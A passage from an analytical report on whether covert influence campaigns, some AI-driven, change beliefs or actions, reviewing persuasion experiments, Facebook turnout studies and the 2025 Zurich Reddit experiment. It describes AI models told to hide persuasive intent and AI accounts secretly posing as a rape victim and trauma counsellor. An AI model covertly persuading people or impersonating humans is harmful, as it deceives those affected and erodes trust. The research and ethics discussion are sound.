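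Neither study was a randomised experiment. People who follow accounts that repost Russian material differ from those who don't, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured or that stayed constant. They also could not tell which posts people read. Bail and colleagues studied a period after Twitter had suspended many of the accounts, and left out independents, whose views may be easier to change. Both studies covered only Twitter, although the Internet Research Agency organised most of its events on Facebook.

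Some evidence points the other way. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper which found that Twitter users changed how often they tweeted and the tone of their tweets after the agency's bots contacted them. The working paper reports this as a correlation. The bots may have contacted people who were already becoming more involved in politics, and a change of tone is not necessarily a change of belief.

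### Small networks and established broadcasters

Newer campaigns mostly seem to have smaller audiences than the Internet Research Agency did. Most of the networks that Anthropic and OpenAI rated in 2026 were in Categories 1 to 3 of the Breakout Scale, which means investigators had not seen mainstream media pick up their material. Some had almost no audience outside their own accounts, so they could not have changed many minds directly, however good their AI-written arguments were.

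The exceptions, such as the Category 4 radio operation in the Central African Republic and the former Sputnik Moldova editor's articles, had broadcasters that carried their material. A radio station already has listeners, who may trust it and will hear political items during regular programming without having to look for them.

Nobody has measured what those listeners came to believe, but there is evidence that broadcasting can affect votes. In a 2018 study, Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas compared Ukrainian communities that could receive Russian television with similar ones that could not. Reception increased support for pro-Russian parties in the 2014 elections, mainly among people who already leaned that way. Russian television had broadcast openly for years, so this result is weak evidence about what a new network of fake accounts can do. It does suggest that investigators should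 worry more about an operation that gains a regular place on the air than about one that gains another thousand accounts.

### How long a change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month after the conversations with GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' experiment. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, the loss of confidence lasted for up to 21 days.

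In an earlier part of their study, Velez and colleagues also tested whether persuasion lasts. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. People whose chatbot took a positive view of social media became 0.168 standard deviations more positive about it. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 standard deviations, about 60% of the original effect.

So a single conversation can have an effect for weeks, long enough to matter if it happens shortly before a vote. None of these follow-ups went beyond about a month. Most of the 707 positions in the British experiments were not the subject of an active campaign. During an election, people would hear the other side more often, so the effect might fade faster.

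Correcting a false claim may not remove its effect. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes experiments by Emily Thorson in which a false claim could continue to affect people's attitudes after they had learned that it was false, an effect she calls "belief echoes". A platform that removes a network and publishes a correction should therefore not assume that the opinions of the network's readers will return to where they were.

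### From an audience to a lasting change

Reach, attention, persuasion and persistence can be combined in one estimate:

average lasting shift = (audience × share who pay attention × immediate effect × share of the effect remaining) ÷ population

The table applies it to two real audiences and one imaginary campaign that contacts every voter in a region of one million people.

| | Iranian meme network, 2026 | Russian accounts on Twitter, 2016 | Imaginary chat campaign |
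|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 79,400 | 32 million | 1 million |
| Share who pay attention (assumed) | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Immediate effect, in percentage points | 6.1 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| Share remaining after a month | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Population | 155 million voters | 245 million adults | 1 million voters |
| Average lasting shift, in percentage points | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

For the chat campaign, the calculated average shift is 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 9.0 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.18 points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale. This is not a change in vote share.

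The immediate effects are Hackenburg and colleagues' results for GPT-4o. The first two columns use their figure for a single message, and the third uses their figure for a conversation. The 40% also comes from their conversations, and the effects of single messages may fade at a different rate. The shares of people who pay attention are guesses. Most of the other assumptions make the campaigns look more effective. For example, the first column counts every follower as a different American voter and treats a meme as being as persuasive as a 200-word argument.

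The share of voters who pay attention makes the most difference because it has the widest plausible range. Even with an unusually persuasive chatbot, the imaginary campaign would move average opinion by one point only if about 28% of the region's voters completed a conversation. Doubling the persuasive effect would not help much if only one voter in 20 replied.

Small audiences matter more when they are concentrated in one place. If all 79,400 followers of the Iranian network lived in a city with 100,000 voters, the same assumptions would give a shift of about 0.19 points. This is one reason to look more closely at campaigns aimed at local elections, where a small following can be a large share of the voters.

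The calculation leaves out people who pass the message on, which would increase the audience, and opposing messages, which might reduce the effect. It counts each person's exposure once. Multiplying the effect by the number of posts would be a mistake, since people in Velez and colleagues' experiment who had more covert conversations were no more persuaded than those who had fewer.

### False majorities

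One objection to this calculation is that a campaign could work by making an opinion look popular, even if its arguments aren't persuasive, because people often take account of what others seem to think.

There is some direct evidence that these campaigns can change what people believe. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* cites an astroturfing experiment, published in 2021, in which Thomas Zerback and colleagues showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments posing as the views of ordinary internet users. The comments could change readers' opinions and make readers less certain, even when the researchers had warned them beforehand. But the comments also made claims about the issues, and those claims may have had more effect than the impression of popular support.

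In another experiment, reported in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of approval alone by adding a single up-vote to randomly chosen comments on a news site. Those comments scored 25% higher on average than comments left alone. When the researchers added a down-vote instead, other users tended to correct it. A fake up-vote can therefore attract real ones, which supports the logic behind the Israeli network's automated comments. But the experiment only measured how users rated comments, and they may have up-voted a comment without changing their view of its subject.

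These results make the route plausible, but they don't show that real networks have changed what people think the majority believes. To test that, researchers could ask people to estimate public support for a policy before and after a campaign reached them, and compare the answers with a proper poll. Networks whose posts receive no engagement probably wouldn't change these estimates, because people have to see the posts to mistake them for majority opinion.

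### News coverage

Journalists can give a campaign a much larger audience than its own accounts have. In 2018, Josephine Lukito and Chris Wells examined 33 major American news outlets and found that 32 had published at least one story containing a tweet from the Internet Research Agency. The stories often quoted the tweets as examples of what ordinary Americans thought. Eady and colleagues counted only posts on Twitter, so their figures would leave out the readers of these stories.

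This is direct evidence that the media carried the campaign's material, but not that it persuaded readers. A single tweet in an article about something else resembles the covert chatbot's passing mentions, which had little effect. Coverage might matter more if it changed which subjects people thought were important. Bail and colleagues say they could not test for that, or for changes in what the media reported.

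The emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats in 2016 are a stronger example. News organisations covered them for months, and the documents were real, so readers had more reason to care about them than about an anonymous tweet. Eady and colleagues exclude hacking from their conclusions, so their study does not show that all Russian interference in that election failed. The coverage of the emails is also not evidence that the fake Twitter accounts succeeded.

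### Distrust

A campaign might also damage trust in elections or make political opponents dislike each other more. The studies of Twitter users tested part of this. Bail and colleagues found no significant change in how warmly people felt about the other party or whether they would be unhappy to have one of its members in the family. Eady and colleagues found no sign that exposed users came to see the candidates as further apart.

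Eady and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about the 2016 result could have made people more willing to believe later claims of electoral fraud. They did not measure this effect, and their method was poorly suited to detecting it. They compared users who had seen Russian posts with users who had not, but news about Russian interference reached both groups. If that news made everyone less trusting, the comparison would show no difference.

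Velez and colleagues provide a little direct evidence of how people react when they sense covert persuasion. Participants who used the covert chatbot were more likely to say that it felt biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But their stated trust in the platform did not fall, and the experiment did not measure whether they became more suspicious of politics in general.

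Publicity about a failed campaign could therefore do more harm than the campaign itself. Far more people probably saw X's announcement about Chinese accounts and data centres than saw the accounts' posts, and some who saw the announcement may have concluded that neighbours who opposed a data centre were repeating foreign propaganda. Nobody has measured whether they did. Companies could reduce the risk by stating how many people saw a network's posts when they announce its removal.

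## Whether these campaigns change what people do

A campaign that recruits people who already agree with it can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. People also sometimes become less hostile to a cause but do nothing for it.

Suppose 400 people in a town sympathise with a petition and 600 oppose it. One message makes every opponent 10 points more favourable on a 100-point scale, but none of them signs. A second message changes nobody's opinion but gets 80 of the sympathisers to sign. An opinion survey would show an average shift of 6 points for the first message and none for the second, even though only the second produced signatures.

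### Signatures on real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of effect in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

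The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026, when the researchers used newer models and different instructions. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in 2025 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.5 to 0.5) and 0.18 across eight strategies in 2026 (roughly −0.6 to 0.8). With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate link.

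Better evidence comes from the models that concentrated on facts about the issue. In 2026, this strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. But every strategy increased signing, so having the conversation mattered more than which strategy the model used.

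Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. This analysis was exploratory, but it is consistent with the Russian-organised rallies of 2016, where the people who attended were already convinced. A chatbot may therefore get supporters to act even if it doesn't make them more enthusiastic.

The models were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, and the researchers told participants about this afterwards. The petitions and the organisations behind them were real. The experiments therefore tested persuasion with a hidden purpose, but without the false identities and fake supporters of a covert campaign.

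### Which outcomes are the best evidence

Studies of "action" measure very different things. The table ranks them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | Why it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | It costs nothing, and people may want to please whoever asked | 62,500 accounts said they would attend Russian-run events, with no record of how many people came |
| Click | It takes a second, and software can do it | A Facebook notice with friends' pictures raised clicks on an "I Voted" button by 2.1 points |
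| Signature | It takes little effort, and the name may be false | AI conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 and 19.7 points |
| Money | In experiments, people usually give away a bonus they have only just received | AI conversations raised donations by 21p out of a £1 bonus |
| Vote | Official records show who voted, but not for whom | The Facebook notice raised turnout by 0.39 points |
| Attendance | It is hard to count and to trace to one message | None of the experiments described here measured it |

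The examples involve different messages and audiences, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The order is also only approximate, because giving away 20p of an unexpected bonus is a smaller commitment than signing a petition in a country that punishes dissent.

The 2025 petition experiment allows a fairer comparison because it measured several outcomes after the same conversations. Signing rose by 12.8 points, but participants gave only an extra 4.9% of their bonus to the organisation. They could also raise money for it by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and the conversations added 2.3 clicks. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. People seem to have been more willing to sign a petition than to give money or effort.

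Google DeepMind used weaker measures in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the studies about public policy, participants said whether they would anonymously sign a petition and whether they would give part of their bonus to a civic group. Participants gave up nothing by agreeing to sign, but the donation tested whether they would give up money, because they believed the group was real, although it did not exist.

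The DeepMind studies used a more demanding comparison. Their control group read cards that favoured one side of the issue, whereas the control group in the petition experiments had a conversation about something unrelated. The comparison with cards is closer to the choice a campaign faces, because it shows what a chatbot conversation adds over ordinary campaign material.

### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

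The strongest results on money come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments, beginning with opinions on British policies. Elite debaters, some of them world champions, chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI models still moved opinion 6.0 points more than the debaters did.

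The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. Much of the remaining lead seems to have come from speed. The AI sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while uncoached debaters took 95 seconds to send 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

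The fourth experiment tested whether this advantage extended to donations. The researchers recruited 2,888 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, others chatted with one of 18 canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

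The charity suited the canvassers because AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes for doing well.

| Conversation partner | Participants | Extra donation per person, compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
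| Control group | 341 | – | – |

Claude's effect was about 3.2 times the canvassers', but that multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p per person. The difference between the two effects, 14.7p per person, is more reliable, with an interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. The sums were small. Claude's conversations raised about £325 more in total than the same number of control conversations would have, and the canvassers' conversations raised about £67 more.

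Text chat probably didn't suit the canvassers, who could not use their voice or appearance. They also could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, which earlier research had found effective. The result is good evidence that AI can outperform professionals at raising small donations by text, but weaker evidence about doorstep conversations.

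When the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they no longer detected an effect from either kind of conversation. A short-lived effect would be a serious weakness for a charity that wants regular donors, but less so for a campaign that needs people to turn up once.

### The Facebook voting experiments

The classic test of online mobilisation used a much simpler message. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) showed about 60 million American Facebook users a notice at the top of their feed on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. The notice had a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,044 users saw the notice without the pictures, and 613,096 saw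 no notice.

The researchers checked official voting records for 6.3 million users. People who saw the notice with friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw nothing. The notice without pictures had an estimated effect of zero, although it showed how many strangers had clicked the button.

This matters for covert campaigns because fake accounts can easily pose as a crowd of strangers but not as a person's own friends. However, the groups without pictures were so small that the study could have missed an effect of half a point.

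The experiment also shows that clicks can overstate an effect. Adding friends' pictures to the notice raised clicks on the "I Voted" button by 2.08 percentage points, more than five times its effect on voting.

A user's likelihood of voting also rose by about 0.22 percentage points for each close friend who had seen the notice with pictures. Bond and colleagues identified close friends by how often they interacted on Facebook, and found no such effect from other Facebook friends. They estimated that the notice produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

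### How a small effect became a large total

Multiplying 60 million users by 0.39% gives 234,000 votes, not 60,000. The published figure is lower because it counts only users whom the researchers could match to voting records, then scales up for states whose records they did not have:

extra votes = effect × matched users ÷ share of registered voters in the states covered

For 2010, this is 0.0039 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40, or about 61,000 direct votes. The formula assumes that the notice had no effect on users whom the researchers could not match because of nicknames or missing details, so the true total could be higher. It could also be much lower, because the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, which gives between 9,000 and 114,000 direct votes. The interval is wide, even with 61 million people in the experiment, because only 1% of them saw no notice.

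Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the test at the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among users assigned to receive the messages and 73.91% among those assigned none. That 0.17-point difference could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44.

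The same formula gives 0.0024 × 14.5 million ÷ 0.40, or about 87,000 direct votes. The replication rounds this to 90,000 and estimates another 180,000 votes through close friends. It supports the original finding, but neither study measured the effect precisely. In both studies, users knew that Facebook had posted the notice, and the friends shown in it were real.

### How many people a campaign needs

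Elections are a difficult target because so many people vote. Other kinds of action need far fewer participants. The number of people a campaign has to reach is:

people reached = extra participants needed ÷ effect per person

The table uses the effect of the 2010 Facebook notice and the larger of the two petition effects.

| Extra participants needed | People who see a notice (0.39 points) | People who complete an AI conversation (19.7 points) |
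|---|---|---|
| 10 comments to a local board | About 2,600 | About 50 |
| 500 people at a rally | About 128,000 | About 2,500 |
| 10,000 votes | About 2.6 million | About 51,000 |

These figures are illustrative, because a notice that gets people to vote may not get them to a rally, and attending a rally takes more effort than signing a petition. If one person in 20 replies, a campaign must contact about 50,000 people to have 2,500 conversations.

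If all 79,400 followers of the Iranian meme network were real voters in one country, and its posts raised turnout as much as Facebook's notice did, the network would add about 310 votes. That would almost never decide a national election, but 310 people would far outnumber the crowds at the two Houston rallies of 2016. Even ten comments would be noticeable on most items before the Southern California air quality board.

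### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have tested covert, coordinated recruitment as a whole. Such an experiment would have a network of false personas ask strangers to act together, then compare those strangers with similar people the network had not contacted. The petition and donation experiments used one AI partner and genuine causes. The Facebook experiments used real friends and an openly identified sender.

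One obstacle to testing these campaigns is the number of people required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.39-point rise in turnout, researchers would need about 260,000 people in each group if half would have voted anyway. Detecting a 12.8-point rise in petition signing would take fewer than 250 in each group. Researchers could therefore study petition signing with small groups, but a realistic test on voting would mean deceiving hundreds of thousands of people.

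### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The ethical obstacle became clear in 2025, when University of Zurich researchers revealed that they had secretly tested AI on r/ChangeMyView. People on this Reddit forum of nearly four million users post opinions for others to dispute, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 9% to 18% of AI-written comments earned a delta, depending on the version, compared with 3% of human comments. Personalised comments earned one 18% of the time and generic ones 17%. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because people later deleted the others. They assigned posts to the three AI versions at random, but the human comments they used for comparison were whatever other users had written. The software also drafted 16 replies to each post and published the one that another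 AI model ranked highest.

Even if AI was as persuasive as these figures suggest, they don't measure recruitment, because a delta only records a change of view by someone who had asked for counterarguments. Shadow bans also weaken the experiment's evidence that AI accounts can go unnoticed. According to the draft, users never raised concerns about AI, but the bans hid the posts of 21 of the team's original 34 accounts within two weeks (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

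The forum's members and moderators had not agreed to the experiment, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The AI accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said the study had harmed the forum because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people.

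The researchers replied that asking for consent would have defeated the purpose, since people behave differently when they know somebody may be trying to persuade them. This problem limits nearly every experiment described here. But Ho reports that the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the team switched from arguments about values to personalised replies without seeking approval for the change.

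The university at first defended the study's value and called its risks minimal, although it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers may study people without their consent if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the intrusion. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission for the Reddit study as well, and thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant it was no longer low-risk.

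A study of covert recruitment would have even more trouble meeting these conditions. Withdrawing their data would not undo a participant's arrest at a protest or a vote they had already cast. The study could also harm people who never took part, such as residents affected when fake supporters help to defeat a rule.

### What could stand in for it

Researchers could test Granovetter's threshold model directly with volunteers who consent to deception in general. The volunteers would join a private social network, knowing that some accounts might be fake but not which ones, and researchers would vary how many fake supporters appeared beside a real but uncontroversial petition. Volunteers would probably be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the experiment might underestimate the effect of fake supporters.

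Researchers can use natural experiments without deceiving anyone, because these rely on differences in exposure that the researchers did not create. If a platform removed a network shortly before a planned protest, researchers could compare attendance in towns where the network had many followers with attendance in similar towns where it had few. The timing of the removal would have to be unrelated to the protest, but a platform may well act because a protest is approaching. An earlier study used Russian holidays, when the Internet Research Agency's staff posted less, to look for changes in daily election odds. Researchers could make a similar comparison using event sign-ups or attendance if the platform shared records of who had seen the posts.

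After a takedown, a platform could also run a randomised test while still telling everyone who had signed up for an event that the organiser was fake. It would tell some of them, chosen at random, how many of the other sign-ups were fake too. Comparing how many people in each group still came would show whether the false numbers had affected their decisions, but not how many people the network had recruited in the first place.
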